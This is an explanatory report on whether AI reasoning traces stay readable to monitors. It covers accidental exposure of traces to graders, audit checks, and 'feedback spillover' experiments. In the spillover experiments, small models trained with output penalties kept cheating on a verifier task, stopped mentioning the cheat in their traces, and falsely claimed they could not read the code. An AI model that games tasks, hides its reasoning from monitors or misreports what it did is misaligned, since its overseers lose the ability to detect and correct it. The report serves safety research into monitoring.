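OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes the ideal as something to work towards: a safety case, which is a full argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's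 step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists this technical safeguard as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought".

According to The Indian Express, the same guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their environments. A grader that can't see the reasoning trace can apply that penalty only to what the model did or wrote outside it. The two recommendations are compatible, but together they reward cheating in ways that don't show in actions or answers.

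OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects them to change, so they are evidence of what the company intends to do, not of how reliably it does it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says the company has since introduced safety cases and evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Those evaluations could reveal damage from a blinding failure if the damage is large enough to detect.

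### Four known exposures

Outsiders know of three cases in which Anthropic exposed a model's reasoning to training pressure. Redwood Research attributes the Claude Opus 4 case to unclear priorities, since Anthropic does not seem to have decided whether it wanted to avoid training on reasoning traces. METR and Anthropic later clarified what had happened.

The other two were technical errors. One affected less than 0.01% of samples in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. The other allowed reward code to see traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic says these episodes came from tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the trace also reached preference models. This second error also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

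Language-model graders could see reasoning traces during some of the training of several recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI discovered this after building a system that automatically detects such access and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (recorded attempts).

| Models | Cause | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
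| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about training on traces | No figure in Redwood's review |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Technical error, mostly late in training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Technical error in three areas of training | About 8% of episodes |
| OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders had access to traces | 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories |

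These percentages measure different things, so the larger one does not necessarily mean that the trace had more influence on the reward. Anthropic's 8% covers all episodes in which reward code could see the trace, and some of that code may have ignored it. OpenAI's 1.5% covers trajectories scored by a language model that read transcripts. Redwood was unsure whether the 1.5% referred to all of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning or only to the portion that the problem affected.

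When Anthropic disclosed the smaller Opus 4.6 error in that model's system card, it had not yet noticed the larger error in the same model's training. Redwood argues that the first discovery should have led Anthropic to rework its process, at least for this kind of mistake. It also worries that such mistakes will become more common as companies give more of their development work to AI systems, which mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check. Anthropic does not believe that the errors it found in developing Mythos Preview pose significant safety risks at the model's current level of ability, but it concedes that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

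In its review of the Anthropic cases, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces free of this pressure, partly because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave. OpenAI's disclosure came afterwards. A model can be generally candid even if graders have read a small share of its traces, so outsiders can't conclude from a few frank examples that blinding worked.

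### Whether Anthropic's models changed

Anthropic does not know whether the 8% exposure significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it is plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. The best evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model is given an ordinary task and a secret side task, and must complete the side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long traces, earlier models succeeded undetected about 0% of the time, and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. Anthropic thinks this suggests a modest but notable improvement in the model's control over its trace. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a similar private test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

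The exposure may have contributed to the rise on SHADE-Arena, but the comparison can't show that it did. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance in capability than previous releases, and greater capability alone may help a model control its trace. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, is also a poor baseline, because the same error affected its training. To isolate the effect, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without the error.

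A commenter on Redwood's review of the Anthropic cases suggested an easier comparison. Graders saw traces in three areas of training but not in others, such as software engineering, so a researcher could test whether the model controls its traces differently in the areas where graders saw them. A difference would be informative, although the tasks also differ in other ways. No difference would be weaker evidence, because a habit learned on office tasks may carry over to programming. Anthropic warns that supervising traces in training could affect evaluations on quite different tasks.

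SHADE-Arena could also underestimate the model's ability to hide things. The prompt states the secret task, which may make the model more likely to mention it than it would be to mention a goal of its own. Anthropic tried optimising the prompt and tested a version of the model it had trained to comply with harmful requests, but neither did significantly better. Anthropic did not fine-tune the model on the task, partly because it expected that training directly against a monitor that could see the traces would produce unrealistically good performance.

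Redwood expects that the pressure mostly affected reasoning the model didn't need. If so, incidental remarks, such as a comment that a task looks like a test, are at greater risk from the exposure than the long reasoning behind a difficult action.

Anthropic's safety argument for Mythos Preview relies on a similar distinction. The company has little confidence that traces give a complete account of a model's reasons. It claims only that if the trace doesn't legibly contain some piece of information, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. This claim would mostly hold even if an exposure made the model omit incidental remarks. The incidents therefore weaken Anthropic's argument less than they would weaken one that depends heavily on candid traces. Redwood acknowledges this, and does not regard the incidents as representative of Anthropic's safety work.

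### OpenAI's evidence about its graders

OpenAI investigated its own exposures and concluded that they were unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. It showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, whose review describes two lines of evidence.

OpenAI compared a grader's scores with and without access to the reasoning trace. The two sets of scores agreed about as often as those of two graders that couldn't see the trace and had slightly different prompts, so access to the trace made no more measurable difference than a small change in the prompt.

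The other concerns the trained models. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can read a model's traces, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI supplemented this with experiments in which it deliberately applied pressure to traces to find out how much pressure it takes to change them. All but one of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model OpenAI released. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident a trace sounds. Other properties may change at different speeds, and Redwood would like to see the experiments repeated with traces that occasionally mention misaligned goals.

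Redwood accepts that the evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, but objects that a small effect on the grader could still do serious damage over a very long training run. The comparison between graders is too noisy to rule out a small effect. Redwood considers it plausible that two blinded graders with slightly different prompts would disagree 3% of the time. If so, the test would not reliably detect another 1% of disagreement caused by reading the trace.

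### How rare admissions could disappear

Redwood illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which the model mentions in its trace, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, that it has misaligned, power-seeking goals. The grader gives these trajectories a lower score and treats all the others exactly as a blinded grader would. During training, the model stops mentioning its goals, and nothing else important about its traces changes.

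The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, so the share of all trajectories in which it penalises an admission is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

Redwood's review gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. That figure would be correct if the admissions appeared in 1% of the affected trajectories.

Neither line of evidence would necessarily reveal this. Graders with and without access to the raw reasoning would agree on 99.9% of the affected trajectories, and the 0.1% disagreement is well within the ordinary disagreement between prompts. The monitorability score could stay the same because the model would still write openly about everything the score measures.

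To see how so few penalties could matter, imagine a run of 10 million trajectories in which the model makes such admissions at the same rate throughout. It would make 10,000 admissions, and the affected grader would penalise 150 of them. The other 9,850 would, on average, not change the reward. The model would therefore have a weak incentive to stop making admissions and none to continue. Whether 150 penalties would be enough depends on how strongly each one changes the model and how far the effect generalises.

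Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training run might have contained ten trillion tokens, in which case the trajectories with penalised admissions would contain about 150 million. The review argues that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the run may involve more reinforcement learning than almost any of the research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. With the corrected figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, the run would have to be ten times larger for that comparison to hold. Outsiders cannot check the comparison with either figure, because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

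Redwood would prefer to have a direct measure of the pressure on the trace. In a footnote, it asks for the average difference between the rewards that graders give with and without the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. A related calculation shows why this would help. Let ε be the spread in reward caused by the trace, as a fraction of the total spread in reward. Training on N trajectories should then change the trace about as much as training on

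ε × N

trajectories in which the trace alone determines the reward. If ε is 0.0001, for example, 100 million trajectories would put about as much pressure on the trace as 10,000 that graders scored entirely on their traces. A researcher could compare that number with the amount of training that damages traces in experiments.

The rule follows from the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which each update is proportional to the reward. Reducing the trace's effect on the reward by a factor of ten thousand therefore reduces the pressure it puts on the model by the same factor. Redwood expects this to hold for small learning rates and knows of no strong evidence against it, but thinks the teams who train frontier models probably know much more. The calculation also averages over all kinds of trace content. For the rare admissions, nearly all the pressure falls on one kind of remark, so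 a small ε doesn't guarantee that this remark will survive.

There are good reasons to doubt that this happened. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered it unlikely, though they could not share why. They, or the models they use to search for anomalies, may also have read enough traces to notice if one in a thousand mentioned a desire for power, though less alarming remarks on related subjects would be easier to miss. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the exposure suppressed talk of power-seeking or other concerning matters.

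Even in that case, a monitor would probably still catch many dangerous actions. A model that no longer mentions its goals may still have to plan a damaging action in its trace, and Redwood expects the trace to reveal this about as well as before. The developer would mainly lose early evidence that the model was misaligned. It might also train later models on this one's outputs and pass the problem on.

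Redwood says that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the additional concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It adds that this assessment depends on trusting OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's reassurances rest on unshared evidence, and the published case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favourable results.

Outside researchers may soon be able to check more of this. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to model checkpoints and relevant training data. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer, and whether a model's reasoning about subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can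 ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

### Reading a sample of grader inputs

To check that blinding works, Redwood suggests having someone read exactly what the reward function or reward model received in 100 random episodes from a training run. Reading the stored transcripts isn't enough, because they include the reasoning trace whether or not the grader saw it. The person checking also needs to know that the trace is supposed to be absent. Redwood raises the possibility that miscommunication about this contributed to Anthropic's errors.

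If a share p of episodes exposes the trace, the probability that n random samples all miss the problem is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At an exposure rate of 8%, the chance that 100 samples include no exposed case is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, so a reader who knew what to look for would almost certainly have found Anthropic's larger error. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance of finding even one case in 100 samples is only about 1%.

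| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

A person can read 200 inputs in a reasonable time but not 30,000. Small exposures may still matter, especially late in training, and Redwood suggests focusing some of the audit on the most influential parts of training. If all the cases in a 0.01% exposure fall within the last hundredth of the run, 1% of the episodes in that part are affected, and 300 samples from it give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

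Sampling by environment could also be more efficient. If a mistake in an environment's code exposes all of its traces, reading one input from each environment will reveal the mistake, even if that environment contributes few episodes. A developer can do this before the main training run begins. A purely random sample is less useful at that stage because, as Redwood notes, the developer may not yet have a representative selection of environments. Finding a fault that appears only in some episodes, such as very long ones, would still require more samples.

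### Swapping the trace

The other check that Redwood describes is automated. A program changes only the trace in a finished attempt, then has the grader score the attempt again. A properly blinded grader receives identical input both times, so the change cannot affect its score. If the score depends on the trace, some part of the trace is reaching the grader.

Language-model graders can give different scores to the same input, so the program needs an estimate of how much they vary. Suppose a grader's scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, and replacing the trace lowers the score by 0.1 on average. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4. With 100 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of 0.14, which is too large to detect a drop of 0.1. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.014, about one-seventh of the drop.

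The result also depends on what the developer swaps in. In Redwood's hypothetical case, the grader reacts only to admissions of power-seeking goals. Swapping one harmless trace for another would not change the score, and even 10,000 random swaps might not reveal this reaction. A developer could instead insert an admission of bad intentions, a plan to cheat or an insult to the user, and see whether the score falls. This lets the developer test rare remarks often enough to measure their effect, but only the kinds the developer thinks to try.

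Reading a grader's inputs shows whether it receives the trace. Swapping traces measures only whether the trace influences the score, and a later trace could influence the score through something the tested traces did not contain. A developer who finds traces in a grader's input therefore has reason to remove them even if no swap has changed the score.

Neither check takes much effort compared with training a frontier model. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger Anthropic error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours of work. It thinks building a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks and could have protected Mythos Preview. OpenAI's automatic detection system may now do this for its new runs. For models OpenAI had already trained, the system could identify which graders had seen traces, but the company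 had to use indirect evidence to work out what those models had learned.

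## How pressure on the answer changes reasoning that no grader sees

When no grader sees the reasoning trace, the reward depends only on the answer, but training can still change the trace. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (Marks, Drori and colleagues, 2025), the research note that describes the `verifier.py` task, named this effect feedback spillover. A later, longer study, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025), uses the formula for a training update to separate the effect's two causes.

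### Deriving spillover from the training update

Call the prompt x, the trace c and the answer y. The model writes the trace first and then writes the answer with both the prompt and the trace in view, so the probability of a whole attempt is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The reward is R_task plus R_output. R_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and R_output is the output penalty, which is zero or negative. A program can calculate both without seeing the trace.

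Training tries to raise the average reward. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and taking the logarithm turns the product above into a sum. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

E[(R_task + R_output) × (∇ log p(c | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, c))]

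where E is the average over prompts and over the model's attempts. The sum of the two rewards is a single number, the attempt's score. ∇ log p(c | x) is the change in the weights that would make this trace more likely, and ∇ log p(y | x, c) is the change that would make this answer more likely after this trace. Multiplying out the brackets gives four products:

| Product | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
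| R_task × ∇ log p(c \| x) | Traces that lead to correct answers become more likely |
| R_task × ∇ log p(y \| x, c) | Correct answers become more likely after a given trace |
| R_output × ∇ log p(y \| x, c) | Penalised answers become less likely after a given trace |
| R_output × ∇ log p(c \| x) | Traces that lead to penalised answers become less likely |

Conditional spillover comes from R_output × ∇ log p(c | x). Its strength depends on how well the trace predicts the penalty. Write V(x, c) for the average penalty over all the answers the model might write after trace c. The product then averages to

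E[V(x, c) × ∇ log p(c | x)]

If V is the same for every trace, this is zero, because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to one, so training cannot lower them all. If V differs between traces, the update is the same as if a grader had read each trace and scored it on the penalty its answer was likely to incur.

In the verifier task, suppose a correct submission earns 1 point and an answer that mentions the verifier's code loses 1 point. Submissions are correct 90% of the time whatever the trace contains, but the answer mentions the code 60% of the time after a trace that discusses it and 10% of the time after a trace that doesn't. Traces that discuss the code then average 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 points and the others average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training makes discussion of the code less common. This pressure would end if the model learned to leave the code out of its answers whatever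 the trace contained, because both kinds of trace would then earn the same reward. But the reward would not bring back the discussion that training had already removed.

The algorithms in common use have the same property. Yan and Hewitt trained their models with a GRPO-style method, which samples a group of eight attempts at the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. This difference multiplies the gradient for every token in the attempt, including those in the trace. In the example, if half the attempts in a group are open, an open trace gets −0.25 on average and a silent one gets +0.25.

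Parametric spillover comes from R_output × ∇ log p(y | x, c), the product that does what the developer wanted. It is supposed to change only the answer, but the weights it changes also write traces. After a small step of size η, the log-probability of some other trace c′, written for some other prompt x′, changes by about

η × R_output × (∇ log p(y | x, c) · ∇ log p(c′ | x′))

The dot product measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If weight changes that make the penalised answer more likely also make c′ more likely, perhaps because both contain the word "verifier", the penalty makes c′ less likely too. This can happen even if c′ has no influence on any answer. If separate weights produced the trace and the answer, the two gradients would share no weights and the change would be zero.

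Both causes produce the same symptom, a reasoning trace that no longer mentions what the answer must not mention. In the discussion below *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, one of the researchers regretted the causes' names because they sound like two different observed effects. A reader there explained the conditional route more intuitively, saying that using a word makes a model more likely to use it again, so the safest way to keep it out of the answer is never to write it.

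### The detector and the island

Marks and colleagues tested for spillover by training Qwen3-4B on two puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of text-based tasks. In one, the model reads descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learns which of them activate a detector. It then has to work out whether a new object will activate it, and gives its verdict with a brief explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in that final text. If the word appeared n times, the reward fell by

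min(an, b)

so each use cost a, up to a maximum of b.

In one run with the penalty, the word disappeared from the trace, while in a run without the penalty it stayed frequent. The researchers call this pair cherry-picked, but over many runs the penalty clearly made the word less frequent in traces. This result alone is weak evidence about monitoring, because a model can reason about a detector without naming it, and reasoning about a detector is not misbehaviour.

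The island puzzle is the `verifier.py` task, which the model could pass only by cheating. The researchers tried two penalties on it in separate experiments. One penalized the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that holds the answer. The phrase almost vanished from the traces, but the model passed as often as before, usually by switching to another word. In one trace, the model wrote that "the verifier is expecting the answer" 22. Marks and colleagues count this substitution as obfuscation. It would defeat a program that searches for the phrase, but a person reading the trace would still see that the model got the number from the verifier.

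The judge penalty, which applied to explanations that mentioned reading the verifier's code, gave a more worrying result. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was lenient because its instructions reserved the worst rating for cases with "no doubt", and doubtful cases drew no penalty. The researchers also ran the judge on the traces, but only as a measurement.

Early in training, the model discussed the file openly in its traces. In one, it noted that "the verifier code is given" and that the variable is set to 7, then checked whether the grid had an island of that size. In later traces, it began with "I need to figure out the maximum area of an island" and went through the grid row by row, without mentioning the verifier. In most attempts, it also claimed in its explanation that it could not read the code, as in "Since I can't see the code, I'll solve the problem directly," even though it read the code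 in the same turn. It made no such claims in runs without the penalty.

The model passed 93.8% of the time without the judge penalty and 82.6% with it. Since an honest count always fails in this task, these are also roughly the rates of cheating, so the penalty reduced cheating by about 12%. According to one reader's account of the results, the judge's score for talk of the verifier in the traces fell by about 60%, from about 0.32 to about 0.13. Less cheating therefore can't explain most of that drop.

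Those runs lasted 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000 episodes with the judge penalty, the pass rate was 87% and the score for the traces fell to 0.05. With longer training, the model seems to have recovered some performance while mentioning the verifier even less, though one run can't establish a trend. Another reader, worried about a bug in the judge's software, spent two hours checking the code line by line and found none.

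### Three environments with and without the penalty

Drori and colleagues repeated the comparison in three environments, averaging ten runs for each condition. In each environment, they trained one set of models on task success alone and another on task success plus an output penalty. They then applied the penalty's test to the reasoning traces and recorded how often it detected the penalised content, but did not include this rate in the reward.

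| Environment | Model | What the penalty targets in the answer | Result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal task | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier" or, in separate runs, talk of reading its code | The model still nearly always passes, and the trace reveals how less often |
| Polynomial derivatives | Qwen-14B | The derivative written out in full | The full derivative vanishes from the trace |
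| Questions with hints | Qwen3-4B | Any mention of the hint | The model still takes its answer from the hint, but the trace mentions the hint much less often |

The terminal task is the `verifier.py` task with a model twice the size. Passing it again required cheating, so a high pass rate with fewer detections means the model still cheated, but less visibly. Both the word penalty and the judge penalty produced this result.

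The hint task requires no terminal commands. The researchers chose the "correct" answer to a question at random and gave the model the question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor had given that answer. Knowing the subject didn't help, so the model could score well only by using the hint. When a language-model judge penalised answers that mentioned the hint, the model kept using it but stopped mentioning it in most of its traces. This is clearly obfuscation, because the design of the task guarantees that the behaviour continued. The task is also easy, since the model only has to copy an answer already in its prompt.

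In the polynomial task, the model has to factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree four to eight. Take f(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 3)² as an illustration. A direct method multiplies everything out, differentiates to get

f′(x) = 4x³ + 12x² − 4x − 12

and then looks for the factors. The product rule gives

f′(x) = 2(x − 1)(x + 3)² + 2(x − 1)²(x + 3) = 4(x − 1)(x + 1)(x + 3)

and never requires the expanded form. The researchers put examples of the product-rule method in the prompt, but before training Qwen-14B did not use it. The penalty applied to answers containing the expanded derivative, and after training the expanded derivative had vanished from the traces as well.

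A reader pointed out that the polynomial result isn't hidden misbehaviour. In the terminal and hint tasks, the model can only score highly by cheating or using the hint, whatever its trace contains. In the polynomial task, the unwanted behaviour is writing the expanded derivative, so if the trace doesn't contain the derivative, the behaviour hasn't occurred. One of the researchers agreed that the polynomial case is not obfuscation, and said they had clarified this in a revision of the paper. He mentioned another reading, in which factoring is the bad behaviour and the model continues it undetected, but thought it strange to call factoring bad when the task rewards it.

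Even so, the polynomial result, unlike the other two, suggests that pressure on the answer can change working that the model relies on, provided that the model has another way to reach the result. Reporting a hint is optional, but a model of this size probably needs written steps to factor a difficult derivative, and the penalty on the answer removed one of those steps. A monitor that recognised only the old method would need updating to recognise the new one.

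Drori and colleagues report that they got spillover without having to adjust their environments or penalties. Whenever the penalised content became rarer in answers while task reward rose, it also became rarer in traces. They conclude that training only on outputs "is not a viable strategy for avoiding CoT obfuscation". Their experiments show that hiding the trace from graders isn't enough to protect it. But every penalty targeted a description of the model's own method, the kind of penalty most likely to spill over, so the experiments don't show how much an ordinary mixture of rewards would damage a trace.

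### Objections to the experiments

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah listed several reservations in a comment on the research note. The cheat was easy to carry out and probably needed little or no reasoning. The judge experiment used only one task, so the model could learn habits specific to it. The researchers had also sabotaged that task so that the model could earn no reward without cheating. The penalty was close to a penalty on the model's thoughts, since the judge read an explanation of what the model was doing, with the command cut out. Marks and colleagues accepted these caveats.

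Shah also did not find the results very alarming, because the model that revealed less in its reasoning also had a lower pass rate. The drop slightly supports two readings: that models trained to obfuscate could be less competitive, and that penalties for unsafe answers could partly work as intended. The longer run weakens both readings, and in Drori and colleagues' terminal task the model nearly always passed with the penalty in place.

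Shah asked how many attempts the result had taken, since a long search for a setting that produced obfuscation would be good news for monitoring. The reply was that the researchers had tried the penalties on "detector" and "ground truth" first. They had changed the judge's instructions a few times to get a usable penalty, and the results came from the first version whose penalty seemed to be settling down.

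The most important limit on what the experiments show is that the cheats were easy. Drori and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with earlier findings that models rarely hide reasoning they need. Their models left out steps they did not have to write down, or wrote something that contradicted what they had done, such as crediting one method after using another.

A reader proposed a harder version of the detector puzzle to test this. One detector might respond to warm colours, another to soft objects and a third to round ones, while a final detector activates only for certain combinations. A small model would probably have to write down the intermediate results. If its traces stayed readable under a penalty on the answer, that would support the view that models struggle to hide reasoning they need. If the model developed a code instead, that would be evidence that pressure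 on the answer can produce encoded reasoning.

It is still unclear whether this can happen, as Schulz notes in his discussion of feedback spillover. A commenter who had worked on related experiments said that a model trained with a penalty on a few names had used nicknames or filler tokens in its reasoning, even for names it had never seen in training. But the commenter doubted that penalizing names in the answer would have the same effect, because a model writing its answer has already worked out the solution and can leave the name out instead of inventing a substitute.

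Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper, suggested that the word penalties might merely lower the weights that turn a model's internal numbers into a score for one token. The model would then use that token less everywhere, without learning anything about what looks safe. This would still be parametric spillover, but a crude kind that could not suppress a whole topic. Marks and colleagues agreed that the word results are weak evidence on their own, and said this was their main reason for trying the judge.

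The models were also small, and Korbak expected spillover to decrease with size and with the amount of reasoning training. Another commenter explained that a model that treats its trace and answer as one long response should be expected to apply the same lesson to both, and a four-billion-parameter model may well do so. A larger model might have learned that they are different kinds of writing for different readers. In the derivation, the gradients for answers and traces would then overlap less, and the answer could omit an admission even when the trace contains one, which would weaken both routes. The commenter suggested testing models of several sizes and telling some of them that they might lose reward for admissions in the answer but not in the trace.

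Drori and colleagues used models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Yan and Hewitt provide indirect evidence about the effect of size. They trained models of 20, 30 and 120 billion parameters on flawed rewards that depended only on the answer. They scored monitorability from zero to one, where a high score requires the monitor to flag cheating without flagging honest work. Averaged over their three tasks, gpt-oss-20b scored about 0.20 and gpt-oss-120b about 0.16, so the larger model was no easier to monitor. In some coding runs, both models' traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

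Yan and Hewitt show that a trace can earn reward through its effect on the answer without revealing what the reward favours. They took traces from a model trained to exceed a word limit and had the original model, from before that training, write answers from them. Those answers broke the limit about as often as answers written from traces that stated the aim. The trained model's traces worked without stating the aim because they listed many topics to cover. The experiments had no separate output penalty, so they do not measure how a penalty spreads from answer to trace.

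The problem also persisted without instructions that contradicted the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average monitorability score in that task barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. The traces of gpt-oss-120b became somewhat easier to monitor, because their longer lists of topics made a long answer predictable, but the traces of the two smaller models became harder to monitor.

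### Greenblatt's conjecture about Anthropic's models

There are only guesses about whether spillover has affected the traces of deployed frontier models. In Redwood Research's review of the accidental exposures, Greenblatt suspects that spillover has shaped Anthropic's models more than those exposures did. This is part of his broader "current guess" that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against the trace.

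These models sometimes think in the answer. When they do, the term ∇ log p(y | x, c) in the derivation includes changes to how the model thinks in writing. The more the thinking in the answer resembles an ordinary trace, the more these changes should carry over to the model's traces. Training that moves traces and answers in the same direction might also cause some of this resemblance, by teaching the model to distinguish them less.

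A model that learns from an earlier model's examples could produce the same kind of trace as spillover does. Greenblatt finds it plausible that Anthropic's models learned from examples in which an older model clearly did some reasoning that its trace left out. An omission in a Claude model's trace therefore wouldn't show whether spillover or inheritance caused it.

A paragraph added to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) in December 2025 clarifies that the company had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. This policy is consistent with the conjecture. A company can follow it perfectly and still have spillover, because neither of the two causes requires a grader to see the trace.

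Commenters on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a LessWrong post about strange language in reasoning traces, disagreed over whether Claude's traces show signs of such pressure. One guessed that spillover from answers to reasoning had been a problem in all of Anthropic's models, and had mattered at least as much as the direct training on traces before the 4.5 generation. The commenter found the polished English of Claude's traces suspicious because reinforcement learning on answers alone tends to make a model's wording drift. For example, the odd wording of OpenAI's o3 began to appear even before its safety training.

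An opponent replied that o3 is the exception, because the traces of Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek models are also much closer to ordinary English. The examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning might be enough to keep its later traces readable. The opponent also objected that the argument was hard to test, because no trace could count against it if strange traces are taken as the natural result of training and readable ones as a sign of hidden pressure. Neither side knew what most of the companies had done to their models' traces.

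Readable English is poor evidence for or against Greenblatt's guess, which is about how much of the reasoning the traces contain. A trace can be in perfect English and still leave out the hint that determined the answer, as the traces in the hint experiment did. A developer could test the guess more directly by training two copies of a frontier model, one with the usual penalties on its answers and one without, on tasks where success proves that the model used a particular hint or shortcut. If no grader had seen the traces and the copy trained with penalties mentioned the hint or shortcut less often in them, spillover would be the likely cause. Drori and colleagues ask frontier developers to run such experiments, to check whether their existing safety training already causes spillover, and to explain what they have done about it whenever a safety case relies on readable traces.

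## Using a separate model to write the answer

Parametric spillover happens because the same weights write the trace and the answer. Mind and Face removes that cause by using a separate model for each. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed it under the name Shoggoth and Face. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and an old joke among AI researchers pictures a language model as a shoggoth wearing a smiley-face mask. The mask stands for the polite behavior that training produces, which reveals little about what is behind it.

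Kokotajlo had argued since 2023 that companies should not train reasoning traces to look nice, because he expected models to keep having the penalised thoughts in disguised form. But companies still need to train the answers, because users expect tactful, readable replies and companies have policies on what their products may say. Mind and Face applies this training to a separate model that does little of the reasoning.

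### From the request to the reply

1. The Mind, normally the developer's strongest model, receives the user's request, reasons about it at length and reaches a conclusion.
2. The Face receives the request, the trace and the conclusion.
3. The Face writes the reply, which is what the user sees.
4. Graders score the reply for tone, tact and likely approval, and the developer uses these scores to train the Face.

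Suppose someone asks for an opinion on her plan to open a bakery. The Mind calculates that the rent would exceed the likely revenue, writes that the plan is hopeless, and concludes that she shouldn't sign the lease. The Face turns this into a kind reply that advises against signing. Training for kindness changes only the Face, whereas in an ordinary reasoning model it would change the same weights that wrote "hopeless".

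An agent repeats this cycle every turn. In the `verifier.py` task, the Mind would write a trace, and the Face would write the command and a short explanation of it. Both models would read the terminal's output before the Mind resumed reasoning. The Face therefore decides exactly what the computer runs, as well as how the explanation is worded.

The Face's job is easiest when the answer is short. A small Face could write a thousand lines of code well only if the Mind had already drafted most of them in its trace.

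### Which model learns from which reward

The two-model design comes in several versions, and they protect the trace to very different degrees. Write θ for the Mind's weights and φ for the Face's. If both models learn from the full reward, their average updates are

Mind: E[(R_task + R_output) × ∇ log p(c | x; θ)]

Face: E[(R_task + R_output) × ∇ log p(y | x, c; φ)]

The penalty on the answer still changes φ, as the developer wants, but φ isn't used to write the trace, so the parametric route is closed. The conditional route stays open because R_output also appears in the Mind's update. The Mind gets a higher reward for traces that lead the Face to write well-scored answers, whether or not those traces are candid.

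In the earlier verifier-task example, an open trace earned 0.3 points on average and a silent one 0.8. If a new Face mentions the verifier's code as often as the single model did, the Mind's average reward is still 0.5 points lower for an open trace than for a silent one.

But the Face is also learning. Once it mentions the code a tenth as often as before, after both open and silent traces, the gap shrinks to 0.05. The damage to the Mind therefore depends partly on how quickly the Face learns not to mention the code. A developer could reduce the damage by teaching the Face this before training the two models together.

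The developer can close the conditional route by taking R_output out of the Mind's update, so that only the Face learns from approval. This is called reward targeting, and Drori and colleagues tested it together with separate models. In a stricter version, the developer finishes training the Mind and freezes its weights before training the Face, so training the Face cannot change how the Mind writes.

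Both versions limit what the Mind can learn. Tests can check code, and a program can check a numerical result, but approval may be the only score available for an essay or a piece of advice. A Mind that never learns from approval can't improve at such work through this kind of training. To train it on such work, the developer would have to decide which parts of a reader's judgement concern substance, and so count towards task success, and which concern presentation.

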